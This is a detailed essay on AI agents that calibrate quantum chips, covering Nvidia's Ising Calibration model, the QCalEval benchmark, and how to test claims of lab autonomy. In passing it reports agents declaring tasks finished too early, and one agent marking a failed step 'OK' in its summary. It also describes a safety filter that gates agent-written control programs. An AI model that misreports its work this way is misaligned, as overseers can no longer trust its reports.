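11. The agent reports a pinch-off voltage of about −6 volts, attaches the plots and stops.

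An ordinary script could do everything here except interpret the engineer's sentence, including widening the range whenever the signal did not drop. An agent would be more useful if the Reservoir gave a signal but the sensor did not, because a script could find the cause only if its programmer had foreseen it.

### Nvidia's template for a calibration agent

Nvidia's open-source Quantum Calibration Agent Blueprint is a starting point for building this kind of loop. *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A laboratory writes its experiments as Python scripts. The blueprint finds the scripts by scanning their code and presents each one to a language model as a tool. When the model calls a tool, the blueprint runs the script in a separate process and stores the results. It can also chain experiments into a workflow. Six folders of written instructions guide the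 model. They include a seven-step procedure for running an experiment and a four-step procedure for planning a workflow.

Xu and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, these instructions covered in general terms how to plan, run and retry an experiment, but not which experiments a device needs, what ranges to try or how good a result has to be. The folder for reference documents contained only an empty placeholder file. Every example experiment generated simulated data, and there was no interface to real instruments.

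Xu and colleagues built a competing system, which calibrated most of a 112-qubit chip, and said they did not test it against Nvidia's because of these gaps. Still, their criticism is about what is in a public code repository, so anyone could have checked it.

There is no public sign that Nvidia has since filled the gaps. In a 27 July post whose title describes calibration as "fully automated", Nvidia presents the blueprint as ready to use. It says the blueprint works with version 1.5 of Ising Calibration and with large cloud models, but does not mention instrument drivers or reference material on calibration. The code may have changed without an announcement.

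The blueprint as Xu and colleagues found it had no hardware interface, so it could not have operated EeroQ's chip. That is a reasonable omission in a template, since every laboratory has different instruments. Conductor or EeroQ must have supplied the interface, and probably also any detailed instructions for handling electrons on helium.

### Fixed routines or a free hand

Developers disagree about how much of the loop to give to a language model. Conductor prefers to have an agent supervise fixed routines, an approach it calls "algorithms first, agents second". Search algorithms choose the settings within each routine, and the agent can propose running some routines at the same time.

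The demonstration fits oddly with this preference because detecting electrons with an established protocol is a known procedure, so by Conductor's own argument an algorithm should handle it. The run showed that an agent could be connected to a helium chip and operate it, but did not test the troubleshooting that Conductor considers the reason to have an agent.

Q-CTRL, a company that sells control software for quantum computers, restricts AI more tightly. Guilmart and Shih (2026) argue in *Beyond the "Big Model"* that software should not have to infer from incomplete data what physicists already know. Q-CTRL therefore writes the physics of the device, including the likely sources of error, into a conventional decision program. AI models interpret the data, and the decision program chooses the next step. In Q-CTRL's planned integration, Ising would supply some of those interpretations but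 would make no decisions about the hardware.

Guilmart and Shih support their case with a 21-qubit superconducting chip that Q-CTRL's software calibrated from scratch in "a matter of a few hours" without human help. The median fidelity of its single-qubit operations, a measure of how closely they match the intended ones, was 0.9988. They call this a twofold improvement on what human experts had achieved, which presumably means half the error. The software also revived a qubit that the experts had given up on. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but unlike EeroQ and Conductor, Q-CTRL gives a measured result. The result doesn't show how well Ising performs, because Q-CTRL was still preparing to add it.

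The weakness of Q-CTRL's approach is that someone has to know the physics and the likely faults in advance. That is easier for superconducting qubits, which many laboratories have studied for years, than for electrons on helium.

### Agents that follow written procedures

The 2025 *Patterns* study took a middle course, giving language models control of the workflow but having them follow the laboratory's own procedures. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, call the system k-agents, with the k standing for knowledge. It divides the job among several agents, all based on language models:

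- Translation agents turn an instruction into code. Each one covers a single experiment or procedure, and only those relevant to the instruction become active.
- Inspection agents examine the plot from each experiment and write a report. Researchers can give them written criteria and example plots.
- An execution agent divides the whole procedure into stages. Each stage has one instruction and a rule in plain English for choosing the next stage.

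After each experiment, the execution agent applies the rule to the inspection report and moves on, repeats the stage or goes back. It does not have to reread the full history every time, which helps because language models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer.

In a test with 80 instructions, the system translated 97% correctly when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cao and colleagues then tried it on three neighbouring qubits of a 16-qubit superconducting chip. They deliberately gave one qubit the wrong settings and asked the agents to recalibrate it. The first frequency measurement captured too few oscillations to be useful, so the agents repeated it with a longer measurement time and then completed the calibration.

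The agents' second task was to find a microwave frequency and strength that would make two qubits interact in a controlled way. They searched for three hours, with a limit of 100 experiments and 20 frequencies, and found a working combination at 4,726 megahertz. Using the language models cost less than $5. The researchers could compare the agents' choices with a map of the interaction from an overnight scan that the agents had not seen.

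Cao and colleagues supplied the search strategy by writing physicists' rules of thumb into the prompts, such as increasing the strength after a success and moving away from the qubit's own frequency after a failure. The system also depends on a tidy code library and written procedures, which the team acknowledges can take considerable effort to prepare. A person could not intervene partway through an experiment except by stopping the whole program.

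Even so, the study shows results changing what an agent does next, as with the repeated frequency measurement. A similar example from the helium chip would have made the April announcement much more informative.

### Agents that write their own code

In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes Python code as the experiment proceeds. The assistant, HAL, first measured the frequencies of a chip's resonators, the small microwave circuits used to read qubits. It followed a plan written in ordinary language and fit the data with existing helper functions.

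HAL then reproduced a type of measurement from a journal article. A chatbot extracted general instructions from the article, and HAL adapted them to the laboratory's equipment. The experiment, which tests whether reading a qubit disturbs it, gave a rate of 0.124 ± 0.017 for leakage out of the qubit's two working states. Nobody had written the procedure for that laboratory beforehand, so HAL did much more than select an existing routine. A good fit does not prove that HAL understood the article correctly, so someone still has to compare the procedure with the original.

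Li and colleagues point out that HAL reaches the instruments only through code that people can inspect. That protects the equipment only if someone reads the code before it runs. The Duke team automated this check. Their agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes control programs from scratch, and each one must pass through a filter:

1. The filter scans the program for forbidden commands, such as those that would give it access to the host computer.
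2. It runs the program on a simulated version of the hardware and lists every operation.
3. It compares each frequency, power and voltage with limits that the operators have set for that device.
4. If everything is within the limits, it issues a single-use permit for that exact program. If a value is too high or too low, it blocks the program. If it cannot reach a verdict, it refers the program to a person.

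No language model takes part in these decisions, so the agent cannot get a program approved by arguing for it. The most hazardous equipment is off limits. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms, and the filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen valve. On a helium chip, the filament that supplies the electrons would be an obvious candidate to put off limits too.

Wang and colleagues asked the agent to build five experiments, each using the earlier ones. It cooled the atom with a laser, found the frequency of a transition between two of its energy states, cooled its motion further, drove it between the two states and measured how long a superposition of them lasted (904 microseconds). The agent needed advice only on the third experiment, when the operators told it to take more data and test its fits more strictly. They also asked for a faster cooling sequence,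 and the agent rewrote its program with a different method that cut the time from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

In a later task, the agent needed repeated help to cancel magnetic noise from the mains electricity by sending a matching signal through a coil. It eventually succeeded, and the quantum state lasted almost ten times longer. Along the way, the agent kept adjusting the same two settings after they had stopped making a difference, and several times it declared the job finished too early. When the researchers later gave the same model the individual problems in a fresh session, it solved them. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had the necessary knowledge but failed to notice that its approach had stopped working. They caution that this explanation rests on a single campaign.

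The filter would not have helped, because it checks whether a program is safe for the equipment, not whether the experiment makes sense. It also can't fully check a program whose actions depend on a measurement, because the simulated light detector always reads zero and the filter checks only what the program would do after that reading. The Duke calibrations avoid this problem because all their operations are fixed in advance, and a simple barrier sweep could be written the same way.

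Other developers rely on human approval. In QDash, a calibration tool, an agent completes one step at a time and can use the hardware only after an operator approves the scope of the session. This is easier to set up than a simulator, but it depends on the operator to anticipate what the agent might need to do.

### Keeping the language model out of the fast decisions

QMClaw, a system from a group in Zhengzhou, China, uses a language model as little as possible (Fan, He and colleagues, *QMClaw*, 2026). It makes routine decisions using a small set of explicit rules. It uses a second set, drawn from past calibration records, for common detours such as repeating a frequency scan after adjusting a pulse. The language model interprets the user's request and handles rare cases that neither set of rules can resolve. If one of those cases recurs and the model's solution proves sound, it can become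 a new rule.

The main reason is speed. Fan and colleagues measured 0.19 microseconds for a rule-based decision, compared with 100 to 500 milliseconds for a typical call to a language model. No machine with a million qubits exists, but they estimate that one would need 43.2 million calls a day if a model made every decision, and 432,000 with their design.

For a chip like EeroQ's, the strength of this argument depends on when the agent calls the language model. Under the assumptions used earlier for Wonder Lake, a 10,000-point map from a packet of 45 electrons needs roughly 12 minutes of averaging. Calling the model at every point, at 0.3 seconds a call, would add 50 minutes. Calling it once per finished map would add almost nothing, even if it took several seconds to read the plot, as it did in k-agents. Speed is therefore a good reason not to call a language model during a sweep, but the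 agent could still use one to make decisions between sweeps.

Running the model nearby can shorten the delay. Aegiq, which builds quantum computers that use light, runs Ising Calibration on a small on-site Nvidia computer for this reason, according to The Quantum Insider's *Aegiq Uses NVIDIA Ising AI for Photonic Quantum Computer Calibration* (2026). Conductor warns that the first request to its online version may take several minutes while the model starts.

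An engineer can trace each of QMClaw's decisions to a rule, as with Conductor's fixed routines, but there is limited evidence that those rules lead to good decisions. Fan and colleagues used the system to calibrate one superconducting qubit from instructions sent through the messaging app WeChat. They also tested whether patterns in past records could predict which experiment the staff had run next, using 2,476 steps from 73 qubits. The best statistical model was right 71.6% of the time and a language model 68%, although the team says the language model needs a larger test. These figures measure how often the predictions matched the staff's choices, which may not always have been the best ones.

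## How an AI model reads the plots, and how often it is wrong

An agent that misreads a plot may run the wrong experiment next, or stop early and report electrons that aren't there. EeroQ and Conductor have not said how often the agent misread plots in April. Nvidia has described how it trained Ising Calibration 1. Cao and colleagues tested that model and 17 general-purpose models on the *QCalEval* benchmark, which includes 15 samples from electrons on helium.

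### How Nvidia trained Ising Calibration 1

Nvidia started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that already accepted images and text. According to the model card, Nvidia's *ising-calibration-1-35b-a3b* (2026), the model contains 256 sub-networks called experts and uses only 8 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Each token therefore uses about 3 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters, which takes less computation than using all of them.

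All the training plots were synthetic. Cao and colleagues studied real data from partner laboratories and wrote simulators that draw plots in the same format, including plots of failed experiments. Each plot has a known answer because the simulator set the frequency, the decay rate and any fault. A larger Qwen model then used those facts to write answers in the style of an expert. This produced about 72,500 training entries, which cover all 22 kinds of experiment in the benchmark but include none of its images.

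The training had two phases. The model first saw 23,800 entries in which labelled example plots came before the plot in question, then 48,700 entries with no examples. The team chose this order after comparing five training recipes on a smaller model.

Nvidia left the part of the model that processes images unchanged. The training therefore taught the model to draw conclusions from plots, but probably did little to improve how well it processes the images themselves.

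The finished model can describe a plot, classify the outcome, explain what the result means, judge a fitted curve, extract values or give a status such as "no signal". According to its model card, it has no access to the numbers behind the image, so it has to read a value such as a pinch-off voltage off the axis.

### What the benchmark asks

*QCalEval* has 243 samples from 22 families of experiment, with 186 samples simulated and 57 from real hardware. Nvidia's model card describes the whole test as synthetic, which conflicts with the paper's count. Each sample is one or more plots with reference answers to six questions. The two co-authors from EeroQ, Niyaz Beysengulov and Elena Glen, also worked on the company's hardware papers.

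The table gives scores out of 100 for Ising Calibration 1, the Qwen model it came from, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models tested. The models were given no worked examples.

| Question | Task | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Ising Calibration 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Describe the plot's type, axes and main features | 86.8 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Outcome | Choose between expected behaviour, suboptimal parameters, anomalous behaviour and apparatus issue | 39.9 | 67.1 | 57.2 |
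| Significance | Explain what the result implies and what to do next | 45.7 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Fit | Say whether a fitted curve is reliable, unreliable or absent | 52.7 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| Parameters | Extract physical values from the plot | 57.8 | 62.5 | 71.5 |
| Diagnosis | Choose a status specific to the experiment, such as "success" or "no signal" | 50.6 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| Average | | 55.5 | 74.7 | 72.3 |

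Even in the zero-shot test, the prompt for every question except the description includes a short explanation of what the experiment measures and what a good result looks like. The diagnosis prompt also lists the possible statuses.

Ordinary programs score four of the questions, including the diagnosis. Scores for the description and the significance question depend partly or wholly on two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compare each answer with a checklist. The same two models, which are also being tested, expanded the experts' brief notes into the reference answers. Experts reviewed the cases where the two models' drafts disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest. Helping to write the reference answers and judge the responses could give both models a small advantage, but it can't have helped GPT-5.4 much, since several other models scored above its average of 64.6.

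### Scores on single plots

All the models are better at describing plots than at interpreting them. Even the weakest model scored 65 on description. No model scored above 67.1 on the outcome question, where random guessing would give 25. Ising's training barely changed its description score but raised its outcome score by 27 points and its diagnosis score by 25.

Ising's lead over Gemini is small. On diagnosis, the percentages correspond to 183 correct answers out of 243 for Ising and 173 for Gemini. Ising also had an advantage because it was trained on simulated plots from every family in the test.

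In a stricter test, Cao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on nine families of experiment and tested it only on the others. With the training recipe later used for Ising, its average score rose from 53.6 to 62.2, a gain of 8.6 points, compared with 19.2 for Ising. Its diagnosis score rose by only about 5 points. The two models differ in size, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of Ising's improvement applies only to the kinds of experiment it was trained on, and that a laboratory with an unusual measurement would see less of it.

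Accuracy also varies widely between experiments. The paper gives diagnosis scores by experiment family for four of the general-purpose models. All four correctly diagnosed every plot from resonator spectroscopy, where a missing signal is obvious. On one type of experiment that measures how long a qubit keeps its quantum state, they scored between 20% and 33%, because many of the failures look like successes.

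### What happens when the model sees examples

A laboratory that has run an experiment before can include old plots with known outcomes in the prompt. Cao and colleagues tested this on three of the six questions: significance, parameters and diagnosis. For diagnosis, they first gave the model one labelled plot for each possible status.

The averages below cover only those three questions, so the columns are comparable. The last row comes from the model card for version 1.5 (Nvidia, 2026).

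| Model | Average without examples | Average with examples | Diagnosis without examples | Diagnosis with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.6 | 85.1 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 81.2 | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | 78.4 | 61.3 | 81.4 |
| Ising Calibration 1 | 67.5 | 44.5 | 75.3 | 42.4 |
| Ising Calibration 1.5 | 69.5 | 81.2 | 76.5 | 86.9 |

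Examples reversed the ranking. Gemini's diagnoses went from 71% correct to 90%, while those of Ising Calibration 1 fell from 75% to 42%.

Ising inherited this weakness from Qwen. In a separate experiment on four families, the original Qwen model diagnosed 24% of plots correctly with no examples, 47% with one and 20% with five. Gemini improved from 44% with no examples to 85% with five, so a model can still do the task when the prompt contains many images. The first phase of Ising's training was meant to teach it to use examples, but it raised the diagnosis score with examples by only 8.5 points over Qwen's.

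Version 1 therefore works better when shown one plot at a time, and a laboratory with a good archive of plots would do better with a general-purpose model. EeroQ and Conductor do not say whether their agent's prompts included example plots. If the prompts did, Ising may have read the data less accurately than it would have without the examples.

The scores with examples are somewhat inflated. In the parameters question, the example always shows the same type of success or failure as the new plot, so if the example's answer marks a value as unreliable, that is a strong hint that the new plot's value is unreliable too. In the diagnosis question, the laboratory needs an earlier example of each fault, which it won't have the first time a fault occurs.

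### The electron-on-helium plots

The closest public test to the April experiment is the benchmark's pinch-off family, the only family with data from electrons on helium. It has 15 samples of pinch-off, the point where the barrier cuts off the signal. Cao and colleagues report diagnosis scores for four models that were given no examples. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from those scores.

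| Model | Correct diagnoses out of 15 | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 73.3% | 48–89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11 | 73.3% | 48–89% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10 | 66.7% | 42–85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 40.0% | 20–64% |

These ranges are wide because there are only 15 plots. They are probably still too narrow, because they were calculated as if the plots were unrelated, and several plots show the same type of failure. Gemini probably reads pinch-off plots better than GPT-5.4, but the gap is only five plots.

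The paper gives no pinch-off score for Ising. Qwen, the model Ising is based on, got 10 of the 15 pinch-off samples right before any special training. Ising was then trained on simulated pinch-off plots, so it may well do better, but nobody outside the project can tell by how much. The paper's list of families also doesn't show how many of the 15 samples came from a real chip.

When asked the coarser outcome question, every general-purpose model scored below 10% on two types of pinch-off failure. The benchmark labels the first as noisy with no transition and the second as "stabilize positive", which presumably means that the signal levels off above zero when it should disappear. A noisy trace with no transition might come from an empty chip, and a signal that never reaches zero might be crosstalk, so an agent that accepted either as normal could report trapped electrons where there were none.

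However, a wrong answer to the outcome question doesn't prove that a model missed the fault. The same list of universal errors includes resonator scans with no signal, yet the four models with published scores by family diagnosed every resonator plot correctly. They evidently detected the missing signal but put the scans in a different broad category than the experts did. Cao and colleagues describe all the listed errors as failures mistaken for "expected behavior", but in two of their four worked cases the model answered "suboptimal parameters". The diagnosis scores are the better guide to whether a model detected the fault, and even the best models misdiagnosed 4 of 15 pinch-off plots.

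### Why a reported success deserves suspicion

In 85% of their wrong diagnoses, the models reported success for a failed experiment. As a group, they labeled 60.7% of the plots with suboptimal parameters "expected behavior".

This is partly because the test contains more failures than successes, which gives more chances to report a false success. But most families have several failure labels, so many random errors would confuse one failure with another.

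One of the paper's worked cases shows how the error arises. The experiment calibrates DRAG, a correction to the shape of a microwave pulse that keeps a qubit from leaking out of its two working states. Software measures the qubit at a range of correction settings and fits two straight lines to the results. When the experiment works, the lines cross at the best setting. In this case it had failed. The points were scattered at random and both lines were almost flat, so the crossing did not indicate the best setting.

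GPT-5.4 described the plot well, scoring 85 on that question, and correctly identified the fit as unreliable. But when asked for the best setting, it gave −0.0117 and described the crossing as clear. It diagnosed "success" when the correct answer was "no signal". Its average score for the plot was 32.2.

In three of the four worked cases, GPT-5.4 rated the fit unreliable but still diagnosed success. This contradiction is possible because the benchmark asks each question in a separate conversation, so the model did not have its earlier rating of the fit when it made the diagnosis. An agent could catch such cases with a rule that rejects any diagnosis of success based on a fit rated unreliable. The rule would not have caught the fourth case, in which GPT-5.4 rated a badly misplaced curve reliable because the underlying data were clean.

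A similar problem can appear in an agent's summary even when no model is reading images. Xu and colleagues published a log of their agent's work on the 112-qubit chip. In the last measurement, the fits failed for all 25 qubits in one group. The agent first marked the step as partial. After several failed repair attempts, it marked the step "OK" in its final summary and listed the 25 failures beside it. A person reading the whole line would see the failures, but a program that checked only the status would miss them.

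### Ten readings in a row

An agent usually has to read more than one plot, and small error rates add up. Suppose it needs ten diagnoses, each has a 75.3% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are correct is

0.753¹⁰ ≈ 0.059,

or about 6%. With Gemini's 89.8% accuracy when it has examples, the chance is 34%. To get ten correct diagnoses in a row nine times out of ten, a model would need to be right about 99% of the time on each.

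This calculation illustrates how errors compound, but it does not predict how often a laboratory's agent will fail. The benchmark deliberately includes many failed experiments, and a working laboratory will produce a different mix of results. The errors are also not independent, because a model that misreads one type of fault will probably misread it again, while it may be right every time on an easier measurement.

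A misread plot doesn't always ruin the run. If an agent accepts the wrong frequency for a qubit, the next experiment will often show no oscillation, and the agent can go back. A mistake in the last reading is the most dangerous, because no later measurement will reveal it. In the April experiment, the last reading may have been the decision that the chip held electrons.

### Version 1.5 and newer models

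Nvidia released version 1.5 in July 2026, replacing Qwen with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that was already good at using examples. The model card lists the same numbers of training entries as for version 1, so the change of base model probably explains most of the difference in behaviour.

Without examples, version 1.5 averages 74.5 over the six questions, almost the same as version 1's 74.7. With examples, it averages 81.2 over three questions, which fixes version 1's worst weakness. But Gemma 4 already averaged 81.2 with examples before Nvidia trained it. The training raised the score for extracting parameters from 76.9 to 85.0 and lowered the one for explaining a result's significance from 80.6 to 71.7. The diagnosis score hardly changed, rising from 86.0 to 86.9.

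The special training therefore helps most when a laboratory has no example plots to show the model. It raises Gemma's diagnosis score by 14 points in that case, but by only about one point when the laboratory has a labelled plot for each outcome.

Nvidia advertises version 1.5 as 86.68% better than its predecessor when it is given examples. The published averages rose from 44.5 to 81.2, an improvement of about 82%. Both percentages are large mainly because version 1 scored so low. Nvidia also describes version 1.5 as comparable with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two much newer closed models, but its post does not give their scores. The *QCalEval* paper's scores for general-purpose models date from April 2026, so 72.3 is best treated as a minimum for what such models can now do without examples.

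Memory can also improve a general-purpose model. Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *RIZZ*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a store of its own successful answers to consult on later questions. Its average on *QCalEval* rose from 67.8 to 80.4. However, the system filled the store during a first pass through the same test, when an automatic checker used the correct answers to decide which attempts to keep. It then answered the same questions again. The result shows that the model can reuse verified work, but not how well it would read new plots.

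Much smaller models may also be good enough. *RiverONE* (Ma, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a model with 1.9 billion parameters that reaches at least 95% of version 1's performance on calibration plots. A model of that size could run on modest hardware beside the refrigerator. It would be cheaper and faster, but it would still make at least as many mistakes as version 1.

Version 1.5 still needs another program to run the experiment. Nvidia's page for the packaged model states that it does not support tool calling.

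### Checking a reading before acting on it

Nvidia advises in the model cards for both versions that outputs "should be validated by domain experts before acting on experimental conclusions". It also warns in the version 1 card that the model may misclassify rare or ambiguous outcomes. Taken literally, this advice rules out the April experiment as Conductor describes it, with the agent acting on each reading without human involvement.

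The agent doesn't have to rely on the picture, because the computer also has the numbers and can test them. In the DRAG case, an ordinary line fit would have given an uncertainty for each slope, and with such scattered points the slopes would probably have been indistinguishable from zero. The agent could then have rejected the crossing whatever the vision-language model reported.

Xu and colleagues built a system that bases its decisions on numerical data and fitted values, and saves a new setting only if the fit passes fixed tests. For example, the curve must explain more than 90% of the variation in the data, and an oscillation must have at least ten measured points per cycle.

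A curve can fit the data well even when the signal comes from the wrong physical process. When the system looks for the transition between a qubit's two working states, it can find a different transition that also makes the signal oscillate. The agent therefore repeats the measurement at different drive strengths and checks whether the oscillation speed changes by the expected ratio. If it doesn't, the agent returns to the frequency search.

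The same approach would suit electrons on helium. A program could check that the signal falls to within the noise of the background level, returns at the same voltage when the barrier reopens, and is absent when the sensor is empty.

These checks make a single misreading much less dangerous, but they depend on someone knowing which faults to test for. A vision-language model is most useful for faults nobody anticipated, which are also the hardest to check automatically.

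No published test appears to compare Ising Calibration directly with another model, or with conventional fitting, on plots from a working laboratory. Xu and colleagues decided against a comparison. They argue that Ising answers questions about one plot at a time, while their model chooses the next measurement from the history of the whole run, so a *QCalEval* score would not measure what their model does. That is a fair reason not to use the benchmark, but researchers could still connect both models to the same agent, give them the same chip and count how many qubits each one calibrates correctly.

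## How to judge what the agent did without human help

Conductor Quantum says the agent did its work "all without human intervention". An intervention is any action or decision by a person between the instruction and the agent's final result. Even if the claim is true, readers may learn little about the agent from it, because it doesn't cover what people did before they typed the prompt, including any decisions they had already written into the software.

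### A procedure for checking the claim

Anyone can apply the following procedure to a laboratory agent, using whatever its developers have published:

1. Fix the start and end of the run. List what already existed when the person typed the prompt, including the state of the chip, the code and any notes the agent received.
2. Divide the experiment into steps, from choosing the question to confirming the result, and find out who made the decisions at each one.
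3. If the code left no alternative, credit the decision to whoever wrote the code. An agent that sweeps through 100 voltages from an engineer's list has not chosen any of them.
4. Accept only statements about the run itself. What such laboratories do in general, or will do one day, doesn't count.
5. Count the interventions, including hints, restarts and runs that people threw away.
6. Ask which of the published facts would be different if an ordinary script had done the work.

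The engineer's list matters because a system can run unattended without being autonomous. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks, and autonomy as deciding which tasks to carry out based on feedback. By this definition, a robot that follows a rigid script has no autonomy, even if it changes samples 100 times a second.

Human help between runs is easy to overlook. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) describe one of their own chemical reactors, which could run for a month without stopping for cleaning. However, one ingredient spoiled within two days, and someone had to make a fresh batch. They therefore report a lifetime of up to a month with assistance and two days without. For a helium chip, the unassisted lifetime would be how long the agent can work before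 someone has to add helium or reload electrons.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a system depends on people:

R = N₁ / N₂,

where N₁ is the number of points at which the workflow must wait for a person and N₂ is the number of consequential decisions. If the April run never had to wait for anyone, its rate was zero. But the rate would be zero whether the run involved one decision or a hundred, so it means little unless the developers also publish N₂. It also misses unplanned help, such as an engineer restarting a program that has frozen.

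### The April run, step by step

The table applies the procedure to the press release and the blog post. "Not disclosed" means neither text establishes who did the step in this run.

| Step | Who did it | Closest wording | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | "just a simple, plain English prompt" | Press release |
| Designing the protocol | People | "a Sommer-Tanner electron detection protocol" | Press release |
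| Making the chip | People | "an EeroQ test chip" | Press release |
| Cooling the chip | Not disclosed | None | Neither |
| Loading electrons | Not disclosed | "an electron trapping and detection protocol" | Blog post |
| Connecting instruments | People | "the teams built a functional proof of concept" | Press release |
| Choosing settings | Not disclosed | "multiple iterations of the experiment across different parameters" | Press release |
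| Running the experiment | Agent | "the agent controlled voltages applied to electrodes on the chip" | Blog post |
| Interpreting the data | Agent | "allowed the agent to determine the success of electron trapping" | Press release |
| Repairing faults | Not disclosed | "will have the ability to both run and debug experiments" | Press release |
| Deciding what comes next | Not disclosed | "decides what to do next", in a general description of autonomous laboratories | Blog post |
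| Confirming the result | Not disclosed | "show the process with plots of real-time data" | Press release |

The agent gets clear credit for running the experiment and interpreting the data. The most important gaps are in choosing settings, repairing faults and deciding what to do next, because in those steps an agent could do something a fixed script could not.

Some of the marks are debatable. The basic protocol dates from 1971, so people designed it, but the agent may have worked out the order of operations for this chip. Someone also had to build the link between the AI models and the instruments, although the agent may have opened the connection itself when the run began.

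The press release and Conductor's later post give different impressions of who ran the experiment. In the press release, EeroQ and Conductor describe a protocol "in which engineers worked to move single electrons" between two regions. Taken literally, this means people moved the electrons and the agent only judged the outcome. The phrase is more likely a loose description of the protocol's purpose, since Conductor wrote explicitly in the later post that the agent controlled the voltages.

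People almost certainly cooled the chip. Quantum Careers' job advert *Quantum Engineer (Spin)* lists wire bonding, chip mounting and cooldown procedures among the engineer's duties. The advert describes Conductor, although the site lists it under Q-CTRL. It is about quantum dots, so it is only indirect evidence about the helium experiment.

Holding this preparation against the agent would be unfair. In its account of an AI agent that worked on superconducting qubits at MIT, OpenAI points out that once researchers have made, packaged and cooled the chip, they interact with it entirely through software. An agent with access to that software can therefore do everything a researcher does at that stage. A helium chip is slightly different, because someone may also have to adjust the helium supply or fire the filament during the experiment.

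Confirming a result requires a separate check as well as a plot. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chose the order of measurements in a chemistry experiment comparing oxidants and identified the best oxidant and the best amount to use. The researchers then reproduced its ranking with a separate calculation from the instrument's data. For the EeroQ run, a comparable check would be to repeat the barrier sweep with an empty sensor and analyse both sweeps without the vision-language model.

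That chemistry agent had less freedom than Conductor says its own agent has. Researchers approved each campaign before it began, and the agent could not change the limits they set or access the instrument directly. But readers know which decisions it made, so the experiment is better evidence of what an agent can do.

### Conductor's three levels

Conductor Quantum divides laboratories into three levels:

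- Scripted: a researcher writes the code that operates the instruments, designs and runs the experiment, and interprets the results by hand. Conductor places most laboratories here.
- Automated: software handles calibration and data analysis by following a workflow that an expert designed.
- Autonomous: an agent designs experiments, runs them, interprets the data, debugs failures and iterates.

Conductor places the EeroQ demonstration at the autonomous level, which requires five abilities. The published description clearly supports two, running the experiment and interpreting the data. It partly supports iteration, since the set-up made several runs with different settings, but this is meaningful iteration only if the agent used one result to choose the next run. There is no evidence that the agent debugged anything or that it designed the experiment, beyond perhaps filling in the details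 of an established protocol.

The scale has no level for an agent that chooses its own settings but cannot diagnose a fault. Such an agent does more than follow an expert's workflow but doesn't meet Conductor's definition of autonomy. If the April agent was like this, Conductor had to rate it either too low or too high, and chose the higher level.

### The claim about debugging

In their press release, EeroQ and Conductor mention debugging only as something such laboratories "will have the ability" to do. Quantum Zeitgeist's *EeroQ & NVIDIA Accelerate Quantum Experiments* describes the project as already "enabling experiments to run and debug independently". Conductor's blog post also suggests that debugging is already possible, because it places the demonstration at a level that includes it.

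Neither company describes a fault that the agent found and repaired. Perhaps nothing went wrong, in which case the run did not test debugging. The companies may instead have left out a repair the agent made, though that would be strange in an announcement about autonomous laboratories.

Conductor says that an agent "does not just retry" when a routine fails. At least by that standard, changing the settings after a failed sweep would not count as debugging unless the agent also identified a cause. An agent that just widens a voltage range until the signal disappears is iterating.

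*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) gives an example of a documented case. AI agents predicted how a group of quantum spins in diamond would respond to microwave pulses, and their first experiment agreed with the prediction. However, repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted during data collection, so the agents classed the result as inconclusive. They revised the measurement protocol and ran the experiment again with the same criteria for success, which the new result met.

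The example is convincing because it includes the symptom, the diagnosis, the change and the new test. The agents also questioned a result that supported their prediction, which is harder than noticing an obvious failure. A similar account for the helium chip might describe how the agent traced a flat line to a packet that never reached the sensor, reloaded the sensor and saw the signal return.

Faults that the agent detected but did not repair would also be worth reporting. The chemistry agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* flagged samples that had failed to transfer, so it did not mistake an empty sample for a poor oxidant.

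### The case for "autonomous" and the case for a lower label

Conductor has good reason to call the prototype autonomous. The companies say that the agent worked on a real chip from one instruction in English, with no researcher at the controls, and judged for itself whether it had trapped electrons. People chose the goal and prepared the equipment, but that is normal even for laboratories that specialists call autonomous. In *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab (2025) allow people to set the goals, maintain the equipment and restock supplies even at the highest level of their scale, which they say no laboratory has reached.

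The case for a lower label is that a script could have produced everything the companies describe, just as it could have handled nearly all of the illustrative barrier sweep. A language model would then only have had to recognise the request and start the script.

Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2025) designed their own scale in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* to avoid counting every natural-language interface as an autonomous laboratory. They want developers to show that a system has authority to act, responds to feedback, recovers from failures and works within constraints. The April agent evidently had authority to act, since it controlled the voltages. Its response to feedback is unclear, and the companies describe neither a recovery nor any constraints.

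The published evidence better supports the lower label. The companies' description amounts to an automated experiment with an English-language interface and an AI model that judges the result. The agent may have done more, and Conductor probably let it choose at least some settings. But it is up to the companies to support their claim of autonomy, and they could do so with a single example of a result that changed the agent's next step.

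### Where other scales would put it

The rating depends mostly on who chose the settings. The table shows how the two possibilities rate on four published scales, assuming nobody intervened after the prompt.

| Scale | If a person fixed the settings in advance | If the agent chose them from earlier results |
|---|---|---|
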